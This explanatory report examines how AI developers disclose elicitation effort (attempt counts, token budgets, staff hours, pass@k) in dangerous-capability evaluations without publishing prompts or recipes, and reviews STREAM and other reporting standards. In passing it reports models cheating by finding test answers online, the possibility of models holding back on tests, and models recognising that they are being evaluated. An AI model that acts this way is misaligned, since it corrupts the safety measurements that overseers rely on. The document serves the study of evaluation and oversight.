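# Reporting elicitation effort through summary statistics instead of full prompts and recipes

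## What is elicitation effort, and why publish figures about it but not the prompts?

Elicitation is the work of getting a trained AI model to show the most it can do on a test, through prompting, tools, repeated attempts or further training. Companies that build the most capable models test them for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and use the results to decide what safeguards a model needs. The results depend on both the model and how hard the testers worked to elicit its abilities. Some developers publish figures about that work, such as how many attempts they allowed, but not the prompts, software or training data. Outsiders then have little besides those figures to judge whether the testing was thorough.

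*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, lists twelve companies with published policies on severe risks as of December 2025. Nine of the policies set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model would need stronger protection, and seven contain a commitment on elicitation. A score safely below a threshold is a reason to release a model with lighter safeguards, so outsiders have most reason to examine low scores.

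### Two readings of a low score

Suppose a model solves 3 of 50 hacking tasks. The model may be poor at hacking, or the testers may have worded the tasks confusingly, given the model no way to run code, cut each attempt short, or tested a version that refuses such requests. We can't tell which from the score alone. A high score is less ambiguous, because a model that solves a task without cheating has shown that it can do it. A score is therefore a lower bound on the model's ability, which may be much higher.

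Elicitation can change a model's score a lot. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) cites results on an 89-task benchmark where a single model solved from about 20% to about 80% of the tasks, depending on its scaffold, the software that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. A company that tested with the worst of those scaffolds and published the 20% would have reported a true number but badly underestimated its model. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers on AI capabilities, makes the general point that a claim about what a model can do, with no account of the elicitation, is a claim about only one configuration, meaning one combination of prompt, scaffold, tools, settings and model version.

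A score may not be a lower bound on a model's ability if testers adjusted their prompts on the same questions they report. The prompts may suit those questions and little else, so the score may exceed what the model could do on fresh tasks. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which brings together government bodies from ten members including the UK, the US and the EU, warns in its *Best Practice* (2026) that elicitation can mislead through this kind of overfitting as well as through weakness. Models also cheat, for example by finding the answers online. The network recommends splitting the tasks into separate sets: a handful for first experiments, typically 70–80% for tuning, and 20–30% for the reported result, which testers should not look at while they tune.

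In its policy on severe risks, the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI regards any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what may emerge in real use. OpenAI (2026) still described that framework as its foundation in May. AI Lab Watch, a newsletter that scrutinises AI companies, replied in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that tests do give a lower bound, but that the whole point of running them is to get an upper bound. The objection seems right, because a decision to release a model with light safeguards rests on the claim that attackers cannot get dangerous help from it, and a lower bound alone cannot establish that.

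A low score is a rough ceiling on what a given attacker could get from the model only if the testers tried at least as hard and as skilfully as that attacker would. In that case the attacker would probably fail too, though a better equipped one might still succeed. Published figures about elicitation are useful mainly as evidence of the testers' effort and skill. The argument also assumes that the model was not holding back, which these figures cannot show. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) concludes that tests of behaviour put no upper bound on a model's ability unless the model cooperates.

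### What the work consists of

AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, describes the common techniques in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*. Testers write prompts that encourage the model to plan or break a task into parts. They give it tools such as a command line or internet access, have it produce several answers and pick the best, place it in a scaffold, or have several copies of it criticise one another's work. AISI cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as using five to twenty times as much computing power in training.

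Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a chosen dataset. METR explains that testers can use it to stop a model from refusing harmful requests, so that refusals do not hide an ability, and to improve the model's performance on the task. Both uses matter most where attackers might do the same, for instance after stealing the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model).

Three more terms recur in published figures. An attempt is one run of a model on one task under one configuration. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, so pass@1 is the probability that a single attempt succeeds. A token budget is the maximum number of tokens (words or pieces of words) a model may read and write during an attempt or a task.

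In practice, elicitation is a search in which testers change something, look at what the model does, and change something else. The International Network advises them to record which settings they tried, which they discarded and why, and to keep full logs, because summary statistics such as average accuracy are insufficient on their own. Much of this advice concerns what records testers should keep, which is a separate question from how much of those records outsiders should see.

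### Whose effort should the testing match?

Under-elicitation is testing that gets less out of a model than a relevant user or attacker could, so judging it requires deciding who counts as relevant. The International Network defines elicitation as reaching a level that suits the purpose of the test, which is not always the upper limit of what the model can do. For dangerous abilities, the purpose usually depends on an assumed attacker, and the company policies that METR collected describe quite different ones. Anthropic's policy at the time had one threshold for models that significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to make weapons of mass destruction, and a higher one for models that substantially help moderately resourced state programmes with expert teams. Microsoft promised to extrapolate from the resources it put into elicitation to those of the actors in each threat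 model. A few weeks of one engineer's work might be more than a lone novice could manage but far less than a state laboratory could.

A single number also can't describe the match. AISI notes that attackers differ in their skill with elicitation techniques, their access to computing power, and their knowledge of the subject, which they need to write good prompts and judge the answers.

*When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, from the non-profit AI safety group Redwood Research, describes "human-bounding" elicitation, in which a red team of testers stands in for the people who might misuse the model. The exercise bounds the risk if the team is at least as capable as those people. In Redwood's example, a red team of a hundred full-time contractors probably outnumbers all the lone-wolf terrorists who might try, and its members are probably more skilled. But once a model's weights are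 public, anyone can go on improving it, so the relevant comparison is with the whole machine learning research community, and no company could hire a team to stand in for that. Redwood treats the assessment as a comparison of labour and skills. Staff hours help measure the labour, but skill is much harder to quantify.

Real novices can also get less out of a model than a routine test does. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave people with little biology experience access to several leading models of 2025 and compared their answers with those of models working alone. On one molecular biology test, the models alone scored 0.492 and the novices who used them scored 0.253. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard short questions, novices with models did better, scoring 0.278 against 0.211 for the best model alone. (A few participants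 had found questions from that test online, and the researchers ended that part of the study early.) So testing a model alone may overestimate or underestimate what a person can achieve with it.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a separate laboratory trial, also leaves the question open. Benchmarks may overstate how much models help untrained novices, but the trial may understate what more proficient novices could do. If novices are getting better at using these models, tests that matched their skill in 2025 may already underestimate what they can do.

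Some company policies don't compare the company's elicitation effort with an attacker's. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades policies partly on whether they justify the company's elicitation as comprehensive enough to match the efforts of potential attackers. The policy of G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, got 50% on this criterion. It lists prompt engineering, fine-tuning and tool use, and says the aim is to avoid underestimating the model, but gives no reason to think these techniques match what an attacker would do.

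### An invented disclosure

The following invented example is a passage that a developer might put in a model report, the document published with a model (also called a system card or model card).

> *(This example is invented.)* We tested the model on 50 tasks, with 20 attempts per task and a budget of 2 million tokens per attempt. We ran it in an agent scaffold with tools and fine-tuned it on 5,000 examples. Staff spent 400 hours on elicitation. We do not publish the prompts or the data.

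This is an effort summary. It describes the elicitation with published figures and category labels but omits the recipe, meaning the exact prompts, scaffold code, and fine-tuning data and settings needed to repeat it. A reader can work out that the developer made 1,000 attempts using at most 2 billion tokens in total, and that the staff time equals about ten weeks of full-time work for one person. The reader cannot tell what the 5,000 examples taught the model, which tools the scaffold had, or whether the 400 hours went into the final configuration or into ones the staff abandoned.

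### Reasons for keeping the recipe back

Two sets of guidance explain why a developer might publish figures about elicitation effort but not the prompts. In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, issued *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations*, which covers only biological tests. On 8 July 2026, the Canadian AI Safety Institute, a government body, published *What information should AI evaluators share?*, which covers the testing of language models in general.

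The Frontier Model Forum and the Canadian AI Safety Institute both put misuse first. The Forum worries that publishing elicitation details could help malicious actors by drawing their attention to dangerous capabilities. The institute compares full publication of a jailbreak test (a test of ways around a model's safeguards) to handing the public a step-by-step playbook. The concern is serious for jailbreak prompts and for fine-tuning data about weapons. It also applies somewhat to scaffolds, since a good one would be valuable to an attacker if results can range from 20% to 80% depending on the scaffold. It applies very little to a number such as "20 attempts per task".

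Public test questions also tend to end up in the training data of later models, which then score well because they have seen the test. Evaluators sometimes plant "canary strings", distinctive markers that help to detect this contamination, but the Canadian AI Safety Institute doubts that anyone can reliably keep public text out of training sets. It also says that withholding a small share of a test helps little, because developers can generate new training material from the released questions. Contamination is a good reason to withhold test items and any prompt that contains them, but not to withhold scaffold code or a prompt that only tells the model to make a plan before it acts.

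Recipes have commercial value as well, and the Frontier Model Forum lists proprietary concerns among its reasons for keeping training data private.

### Who should see what

The Forum sorts information from biological tests into three tiers. Tier 1 is for the public and includes the research question, the general method, results on public benchmarks and the study's limitations. Tier 2 is for trusted networks, such as government agencies, trusted researchers and other developers, and includes in-depth methods and full descriptions of the threats under study. Tier 3 stays with the parties responsible for guarding against the model's risks, usually the developer and sometimes a government agency. It includes private datasets and specific weaknesses of the model.

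The Forum's scheme calls elicitation "model enhancements", gives scaffolding and fine-tuning as examples, and places it in Tier 2. The specific training data used to improve a model on a biological benchmark goes in Tier 3. According to a footnote, many of the experts whom the Forum consulted wanted elicitation details to be public, but there was not enough agreement to put them in Tier 1. As a compromise, the Forum suggests that developers might publish an estimate of the effort, such as the number of hours spent, or high-level principles, such as the use of tools, and leave further detail to trusted networks or keep it private. The invented disclosure closely follows this suggestion, since it reports the 400 hours and the "agent scaffold with tools" but omits the prompts and data.

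The Forum reports that some experts want more openness across all categories when a developer claims that a model lacks an ability. This makes sense because test results give only a lower bound on what a model can do, so weak testing could lead a developer to claim wrongly that the ability is absent. Publishing the recipe also carries less risk of misuse in these cases, at least for now. A recipe that failed to get anything dangerous out of a model is less useful to an attacker than one that succeeded, although it might still work on the next model.

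Whereas the Forum widens access only when it has high confidence that no harm will follow, the Canadian AI Safety Institute asks evaluators to be as transparent as possible and then decide deliberately what to withhold. It too distinguishes three audiences. The public should get enough to understand the results with little risk of misuse. Trusted actors, such as governments and independent oversight bodies, may get more sensitive material under controls. The system's developers or owners may need detailed findings, including its vulnerabilities, so that they can fix them. This last audience is most relevant when an outside body did the testing. A developer that tests its own model already has the findings, so the remaining questions are what to share with the public and with trusted actors.

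The two documents would treat the invented disclosure differently. The Canadian guidance says evaluators should report their settings, including system and user prompts, except for material that would help attackers. A developer that followed it but withheld its prompts would have to explain why they fall under an exception. For hazardous datasets, the guidance asks evaluators to share how they created and validated the data, along with descriptive information and possibly some synthetic examples. This advice is about test datasets, but it would also suit fine-tuning data, and by that standard the figure of 5,000 examples alone discloses little.

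Under both schemes, the public has to rely on people who have seen more than it has. This creates a role for an attestation, a public statement in which an outside party says that it has seen the withheld details and what it concluded from them.

### From a bare label to a full recipe

Companies vary widely in how much they disclose about elicitation. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared what eight companies had reported about it for one recent model each, and found no mention of elicitation for five of them (Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud). In its GPT-5 report, OpenAI gave pass@12 for some hacking tests, but said only that it had applied prompting, scaffolding and custom training where relevant, without specifying which tests got which technique. Google DeepMind gave more figures for Gemini 2.5 Pro, including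 10 to 50 attempts in cybersecurity tests and, for machine learning research tasks, a choice between 43 runs of 45 minutes and 16 runs of two hours. Reporting standards such as STREAM, which covers chemical and biological tests, are meant to set a minimum for disclosure.

The invented disclosure gives more detail than most of these, since it puts a number on nearly every kind of effort, but much less than a full recipe. A full recipe would add the exact prompts, the settings and any fine-tuning data, so that a stranger with access to the same model could run the test again. METR has gone further than the invented disclosure with one component, its agents, meaning the scaffolds in which it runs models. According to METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026), these agents are public, although for each evaluation METR makes a secret copy of the code that only the people working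 on that evaluation can open.

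## What do reporting standards ask for, and what do developers publish?

STREAM has the most detailed rules for reporting elicitation. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed the standard in *STREAM (ChemBio)* after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, academia and AI companies. It covers benchmarks (fixed sets of questions or tasks) that test chemical and biological abilities. McCaslin and colleagues think it would be fairly easy to extend to hacking and other areas.

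Graders give a model report a full point, half a point or nothing on each of STREAM's 28 criteria. They grade only the reporting, so a developer could test its model badly and still get full marks if it described the testing well enough for outsiders to notice the problem. A developer gets no credit for details it published only in a separate paper, because McCaslin and colleagues want readers to have all the evidence in the model report itself.

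Three of the criteria concern elicitation. The first two cover which version of the model the developer tested and which safeguards were active. The third, numbered 3.iii, covers what the testers did to bring out the model's full abilities. A report that meets the minimum for 3.iii gets half a point, and full credit requires more detail.

### What criterion 3.iii requires

The table compares both levels with the invented disclosure from the previous section. Best-of-N means producing N answers and keeping the best. Temperature is a setting that controls how random a model's answers are.

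| Item | Minimum | Full credit | The invented disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | A brief description | How the testers designed them and, if possible, examples | Nothing |
| Sampling | A brief description of the strategy, such as best-of-N | More detail, plus settings such as temperature | 20 attempts per task |
| Tools and scaffold | Whether the testers used any; for agents, a short account of the scaffold, tools and environment | More detail | "An agent scaffold with tools" |
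| Fine-tuning | A description of any that took place | A description of the dataset | 5,000 examples |
| Resource limits | Not required | Maximum tokens or time | 2 million tokens per attempt |
| Staff time | Not required | Not required | 400 hours |

The invented disclosure would score nothing on this criterion because it doesn't describe how the testers prompted the model, and "an agent scaffold with tools" identifies neither the tools nor the environment in which the model used them. Adding more numbers would not fix this, but the developer could reach the minimum with a few sentences, little of which would help an attacker. It could explain, for example, that the prompts told the model to plan and check its work, that the scaffold was a simple loop with a command line and a web browser, that a task counted as solved if any of the 20 attempts succeeded, and that the fine-tuning trained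 the model not to refuse.

For full credit, the developer would also have to give the temperature, explain how it arrived at its prompts, and describe the 5,000 examples. McCaslin and colleagues are particularly critical of vague statements about fine-tuning. Readers learn much less from the phrase "custom fine-tuning" alone than from the type of data and the method. OpenAI's GPT-5 report had roughly this fault when it mentioned custom training "where relevant".

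Under STREAM, effort figures can supplement a description of the elicitation work but cannot replace it. Developers can still earn full credit with much less than a full recipe, because they need to give example prompts only if possible and can describe a dataset without releasing it. McCaslin and colleagues accept that outsiders may be unable to repeat the tests even with a highly detailed report, because the models, scaffolds and tests may be private. If readers would need sensitive details to judge the elicitation, STREAM lets the developer withhold them as long as an outside body attests that the elicitation was rigorous.

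STREAM lets a developer that uses a public scaffold just name it, since readers can look up the code. For that one component, the name gives readers almost as much information as the full recipe would.

### STREAM's model text

McCaslin and colleagues wrote an example of good reporting for each criterion. In the example for 3.iii, an imaginary developer generates five answers to each question and keeps the highest-scoring one. If the first answers score poorly, it generates up to three more with differently worded prompts. Each answer can run to 16,384 tokens, double the developer's usual limit, and take up to 120 seconds, four times the usual limit. Six full-time researchers spent eight weeks on elicitation, outside specialists spent 120 hours writing adversarial prompts, and subject experts gave 40 hours of advice. If the researchers worked 40 hours a week, the total is about 2,080 hours,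 roughly five times the staff time in the invented disclosure. However, the researchers' time in this example covered all of the developer's in-house tests.

The rest of the example describes what the researchers did with the time. They first tried their methods on a sample of the questions and checked the transcripts for failures unrelated to the model's ability, such as broken tools or unclear instructions. They then tried a range of prompts, scaffolds and tools, and asked experts which techniques suited the subject. For a test about modifying biological agents, the example lists the databases and calculators the model could use, and describes prompts that cast the model as a senior research scientist and broke long protocols into a series of questions.

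Details like these let an expert raise specific objections. A biologist might point out that a model with a literature database and a pH calculator still lacks specialist design software that a well-equipped attacker would have. Nobody could raise that objection from the figure of 2,080 hours alone. The figure can, however, show that the researchers had time to do what they describe. A list of techniques cannot show this, because a developer could try ten techniques in an afternoon and truthfully list them all.

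The example doesn't fully meet STREAM's own rules, since it includes neither a temperature nor a sample prompt. It also doesn't say how the researchers identified the highest-scoring answer. If they used the answer key, the score shows what a user who recognises a correct answer on sight could get, and a novice might not be able to do that.

### Figures under STREAM's other criteria

Several of the most useful numbers in STREAM come under other criteria. The safeguards criterion requires a developer to state whether its testers tried to get around safeguards and, for full credit, how hard they tried, for instance in time spent. STREAM's example reports 47 jailbreaking techniques, 39 ways around content filters and three ways to recover knowledge that the developer had trained the model to forget. An internal team spent 240 hours over six weeks developing them, and another 12 hours on a test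 that the model often refused to answer.

STREAM also suggests reporting how many items the model refused. If a model refused 2 of 50 questions, answering them could have raised its score by at most four percentage points. If it refused 30, the score is very weak evidence of what the model knows. This calculation works best for outright refusals, because it misses answers in which a model appears to cooperate but leaves out what matters.

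The criterion on model versions matters because removing safeguards doesn't always raise scores. McCaslin and colleagues cite two chemical and biological tests in which OpenAI's o1 scored higher with its safeguards than without them. They suggest that training the model not to refuse may also have made it worse at the tasks. A developer that tests only a version without safeguards may therefore underestimate the model's capabilities. STREAM recommends testing both versions.

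Developers also have to report how many times they ran the test, a measure of statistical uncertainty, and the results of any major changes to the testing conditions. In an invented example from McCaslin and colleagues, a model scores 47.3% under standard conditions, 52.6% with additional scaffolding, and 63.7% with additional scaffolding, higher resource limits and the best of five runs.

In STREAM's example for a different criterion, a developer decides in advance that a score below 60% is strong evidence that its model lacks a dangerous ability. Under that threshold, the first two results from the test above would count as strong evidence of this and the third would not. A developer that published only the standard result, with its 95% confidence interval of 42.1% to 52.5%, would accurately report the random variation under standard conditions. But readers might take the interval as a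 limit on the model's ability, when a better configuration would have raised the score well above it.

Even with the full set of results, a reader cannot tell which change added the last 11 points, or whether another configuration would have done better, because the third result came from both higher resource limits and taking the best of five runs instead of their average. STREAM doesn't require developers to run such comparisons, and a developer that ran none can get full credit by explaining why.

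### Government guidance on records and reports

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a draft of broader guidance, NIST AI 800-2, on 30 January 2026 in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The draft applies to automated benchmark tests of language models and agents in any subject. Its three parts cover choosing tests, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST wrote this voluntary guidance mainly for technical staff at organisations that test AI systems.

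NIST took comments until 31 March and asked, among other things, which of the practices were established and which were only emerging, a sign of how unsettled the field was. In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published the best-practice document used in the previous section. The document's links to NIST AI 800-2 still led to the initial draft.

The network's document is for outside evaluators who run existing automated tests. Besides full logs and notes on discarded settings, it tells them to record the versions of the model and testing code, the prompt templates and the sampling settings. They should note whether safeguards were on, and describe any attempts to get around them and the effects of those attempts. They should also document how many trials they ran per item and how they combined the results, since a majority vote over ten trials,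 for example, measures something different from pass@10.

One item on the list is that evaluators should record which company's servers ran the model, because the same model can perform quite differently from one provider to another. Some providers limit how much text the model can take in, or store its numbers at lower precision to save money. An effort summary would not show whether twenty attempts were made on the original model or a degraded copy.

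The document is much less demanding about what evaluators should report. It asks them to give the purpose of the test, a measure of uncertainty, and the reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model reasons before it answers. Reporting reasoning effort alongside a token budget is useful because a model on a low setting may stop long before it reaches a cap of 2 million tokens, and readers who see only the cap would overestimate how much work the model did.

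The network's document does not address the further problems that come with testing agents, so it leaves scaffold design to other guidance. This is a serious gap for hacking tests, where much of the elicitation effort goes into the scaffold.

A developer that kept records to the network's standard would already have most of the information that STREAM requires about prompts and settings. McCaslin and colleagues designed STREAM to add little work beyond what a rigorous test already involves, and found when writing their examples that a few sentences were enough for many criteria. The extra work is therefore a weak excuse for leaving elicitation out of a model report. Security and commercial secrecy are better reasons, but they apply to particular details and don't explain why a report would omit the temperature or the reasoning effort.

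### Three reports from spring 2025

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, used STREAM to grade OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose reports from companies that already disclosed more than most. Other developers had either published no report for their main model or written too little about chemical and biological tests to be graded.

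For most of the tests, two of the three researchers graded the report independently and wrote down their reasons. All three then met to settle disagreements, using a majority vote in a few cases. They sent the results to each company's safety team and considered any objections before finalising the grades. Because time was short, only one researcher did the initial grading of the Gemini report, though all three discussed it.

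The grades varied widely, even within a single report. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for one test of laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions about biological risk. Anthropic's best result was 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's was 5 of 19. The Future of Life Institute, by contrast, had found more figures on elicitation for Gemini 2.5 Pro than for GPT-5, mostly in hacking and machine learning tests, so how much a company discloses about its effort can evidently differ from one area to another.

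The companies also differed in what they left out. All three used versions of the same virology test. Google DeepMind gave labelled confidence intervals for its results but no scores for human experts, while the other two gave expert scores but no labelled intervals. Reed and colleagues added expert scores to Google DeepMind's six chemical and biological results and found that Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. The virology comparison is rough because the experts had taken a harder version of the test. Readers of the original report could see only that the model had improved on earlier Gemini models.

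Reed and colleagues report that they found no instance of full details on elicitation in any of the three reports. Of their 23 criteria, 16 were at least partly met in at least one report, and they list the elicitation criterion, 3.iii, among the seven that no report met. This implies that none of the three companies reached even the minimum for a single test, which is only a list of methods with brief descriptions.

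Reed and colleagues acknowledge that many reports include some basic information, but their grading rules give half a point only to a report that contains every element of the minimum. A developer that described its tools and scaffold but left out its prompts would score zero, the same as one that never mentioned elicitation. The grades are therefore good evidence that each report had gaps, but they cannot show how large the gaps were or which company came closest to the minimum.

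The researchers suggest that developers may have held back details that could help attackers or that had commercial value. They recommend publishing as much as possible and giving the rest to an outside body. The developers may also not have thought these details important. None of them could have followed STREAM, which did not yet exist.

The study has other limits. It covered only chemical and biological benchmarks, and its three reports from one spring may not represent the industry. Reed and colleagues also thought reporting was becoming more detailed over time. Grading took judgement, and they expect reasonable people to disagree with some of their decisions. All three researchers had helped to write STREAM, so the grades reflect their own view of what good reporting looks like. But this is less of a worry for the finding on elicitation, because so little is needed to meet the minimum.

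### Model reports in late 2026

Model reports have since become very long. The section on severe risks in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) begins on page 71, after long sections on topics such as health advice, hallucinations and alignment. A report's length does not indicate how much information it contains about elicitation, and the newer reports are more informative on some of STREAM's criteria than on others.

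One of the criteria asks developers to make clear which tests matter to their safety decision. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026) does this by separating the tests that OpenAI used to judge whether the model had reached a capability threshold from "additional informational assessments". It makes this separation for biology, AI self-improvement and the highest cybersecurity threshold. Readers can use it to decide where to look for under-elicitation, because weak elicitation matters much less on an informational test than on a test that could have changed the safeguards.

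OpenAI also describes how it built some of its tests. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes OpenAI's account of Bio-Probe, which tests whether a model can predict which biological hypotheses an experiment will support. OpenAI collected 21 experimental results that seven academics had not yet made public. In each trial, the model reads about an experiment and a hypothesis, then estimates the probability that the experiment supports the hypothesis. Readers can infer from this that the model probably didn't see the answers in training and that scores based on only 21 results will be noisy. These facts help readers judge the quality of the test, but a developer could run an excellent test with poor elicitation.

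Outside testers provide some of the information about GPT-6.2. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of several variants of the same underlying model. One had the full safeguards that ordinary users would meet. Another had its biological classifiers, the separate systems that screen for dangerous biological content, switched off. A third, which OpenAI did not release, had no biological safeguards. STREAM's criteria on model versions and safeguards call for this kind of detail, which lets readers tell whether a low score might be due to refusals.

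SecureBio's results also show why a report needs to identify the exact variant. An early version of GPT-6.2 Astra with the classifiers off rarely refused requests for help evading the screening meant to stop people from obtaining dangerous biological material. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every such request. A reader who knew only that SecureBio had tested the model "without classifiers" could not tell which behaviour to expect.

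SecureBio got access on 26 October, delivered preliminary findings four days later and sent its final report on 13 November. The work therefore took at most 18 days, and OpenAI had only four days to respond to the final report before the public release. STREAM asks developers to state how long they allowed for interpreting results before release, and the outside testers' dates give part of that information here. Calendar time is a loose measure of effort because it doesn't show how many people did the work.

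Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 treats the model as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons but not with novel ones. MCNAIR, which published an outside review of the biology tests for the earlier Mythos 5.1, explains that Anthropic's assessment now focuses on whether a model can replace expert researchers or greatly speed up their work. To answer that question, elicitation must also include skilled people using the model as well as they can, because testing the model alone with good prompts is not enough.

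Anthropic used such people to test Claude Mythos 5.2. (Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model with different safeguards, so evidence about the abilities of one applies to both.) *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results from the model report. Participants worked with the model on one of two scenarios, the first about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and the second about rare earths. In the first, 13 of 16 participants said that they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model, as did 14 of 16 in the second. Graders estimated that the work done with Mythos 5.2 would take 15 working days to reproduce without the model, compared with 8.4 for the work done with Opus 5.5. But no submission from any model so far had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

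These are effort figures of a sort, since they give the number of people and the hours available to them. In the same passage, Anthropic discloses that the teams reported "significant operational issues", which it says were related to particular products and the use of tools and were not necessarily due to the model's abilities. The set-up may therefore have held the model back, and the results may underestimate what a team with better software could do. Few developers volunteer this kind of information, and it helps readers more than another figure about hours would. But unless readers also know how much time the teams lost, they can tell that the results are probably too low but not whether the error is large enough to matter.

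Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 had not reached its threshold for novel weapons. Mowshowitz agrees, but complains that readers need to know what higher number would have changed the decision. Reed and colleagues found the same gap in all three of the 2025 reports, none of which specified concretely what evidence would have overturned its conclusions. Readers need to know how far a result was from the threshold to judge how much under-elicitation would be too much. For example, if better tools might have raised the feasibility score from 3 to 4, that would be alarming if the threshold were 4 but unimportant if it were 8.

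The newest reports also give figures on evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post by cheema (2026) on the online forum LessWrong, discusses the figures for Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit of the model's behaviour, Anthropic's tools for reading the model's internal states linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 36%. According to cheema, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of this awareness's effect on the model's behaviour.

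The International Network similarly asks evaluators to report a model's awareness alongside the results and discuss how it might affect them, but only when the model expresses that awareness in words. The audit of Mythos 5.2 tested the model's behavior and did not measure dangerous abilities, so the 43% is not evidence that the model held back on biology tests, though it does make it harder to assume that the model was cooperating.

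## What do attempt counts and pass@k curves show?

The invented disclosure begins with 50 tasks and 20 attempts per task. Attempt counts are easy to publish because they reveal nothing about the prompts, and readers can calculate more from them than from most effort figures. If the developer adds that the model succeeded in 2 of its 20 attempts at one task, the obvious estimate of pass@1 for that task is 10%. Estimating pass@5 or pass@10 from the same attempts takes a little more work.

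### The standard estimate

If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Testers don't know p, and substituting the observed success rate gives estimates of pass@k that are too low on average. If p is 10%, for example, pass@10 is 65%, but testers who estimated p from 20 attempts would get about 57% on average. This happens because underestimating p lowers the result more than overestimating p by the same amount raises it.

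Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave the formula that became standard. For n attempts, of which c succeeded, the estimate is:

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Imagine picking k of the n recorded attempts at random. There are C(n, k) possible picks, and C(n − c, k) of them contain only failures, so the fraction is the chance of picking no success at all. With n = 20 and c = 2:

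- pass@1 = 1 − 18/20 = 10%
- pass@5 = 1 − 8,568/15,504 ≈ 45%
- pass@10 = 1 − 43,758/184,756 ≈ 76%

The formula is right on average because any given k of the n independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and averaging over every possible choice of k attempts doesn't change that probability. The shortcut is equivalent to picking attempts with replacement, so it can count the same failure several times. For a whole benchmark, testers calculate the estimate for each task and take the average.

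An estimate for a single task can still be far off. If the true success rate is 10%, all 20 attempts will fail 12% of the time, and the estimate of pass@10 will be zero. About 9% of the time, four attempts will succeed and the estimate will be 96%. Averaging over many tasks reduces this error. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) derives the variance of the estimate, which testers could use to calculate error bars.

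The noise is particularly bad when k equals n, because the estimate for each task can then only be 0 or 1. Chen and colleagues made 200 attempts per task to estimate pass@k for values of k up to 100. A pass@12 figure, such as OpenAI gave for some hacking tests of GPT-5, is much steadier if it comes from 100 attempts per task than from 12, so readers need to know n as well as k. *PythonSaga* (2024) points out that the developers of one coding model used 200 attempts per problem for open models but only 20 for models they accessed through a company's servers.

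### What zero successes mean

When no attempt succeeds, the formula gives zero for every k up to n, but the model may still be able to do the task. After 0 successes in 20 attempts, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is about 14%, since a model with that rate would fail 20 times in a row about 5% of the time. A model with a true rate of 1% would fail all 20 attempts 82% of the time, but it would succeed at least once in 200 attempts 87% of the time. So a developer could truthfully report 20 failures on a task that an attacker would probably complete with 200 attempts.

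As a rule of thumb, the 95% upper bound on the success rate after n straight failures is about 3/n, so showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 straight failures. To be 95% confident that an attacker with 200 attempts has less than a 10% chance of success at a task, testers would need about 5,700 failures in a row. That might be feasible for short questions, but it rarely is for hacking tasks that take hours.

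Having many tasks helps somewhat. If all 1,000 attempts in the invented disclosure failed, the average success rate across the 50 tasks would be at most about 0.3%, again with 95% confidence. But that wouldn't rule out a high score with more attempts. If the rate were 0.3% on every task, an attacker who made 200 attempts at each, ten times as many as in the disclosure, would solve about 45% of them.

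### Why a curve is more informative than an average

Two hypothetical models each have a pass@1 of 10% on the 50 tasks. Model A solves five of the tasks on every attempt and never solves the others. Model B solves each task on 10% of attempts.

| Attempts allowed (k) | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Model B | 10% | 41% | 65% | 88% |

Model B is far more dangerous in the hands of an attacker who can easily retry. Model A is completely reliable on the tasks it can do, so it may be more useful to an attacker who gets only one chance, perhaps because a failed break-in would alert the victim. A reader who saw only the averages would think the models equally capable.

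A developer that makes 20 attempts per task can plot the whole curve from k = 1 to k = 20 without running any more. If the figures are exact enough, a reader can calculate from the curve how many tasks the model solved zero times, once, twice and so on, but not which tasks those were. The developer could instead publish the number of successes on each task, which for the invented disclosure would be a list of 50 numbers. The list would reveal nothing about the prompts. If it came with even a rough description of each task, experts could see whether the model failed on the steps that matter most to an attacker.

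### Extrapolating to more attempts

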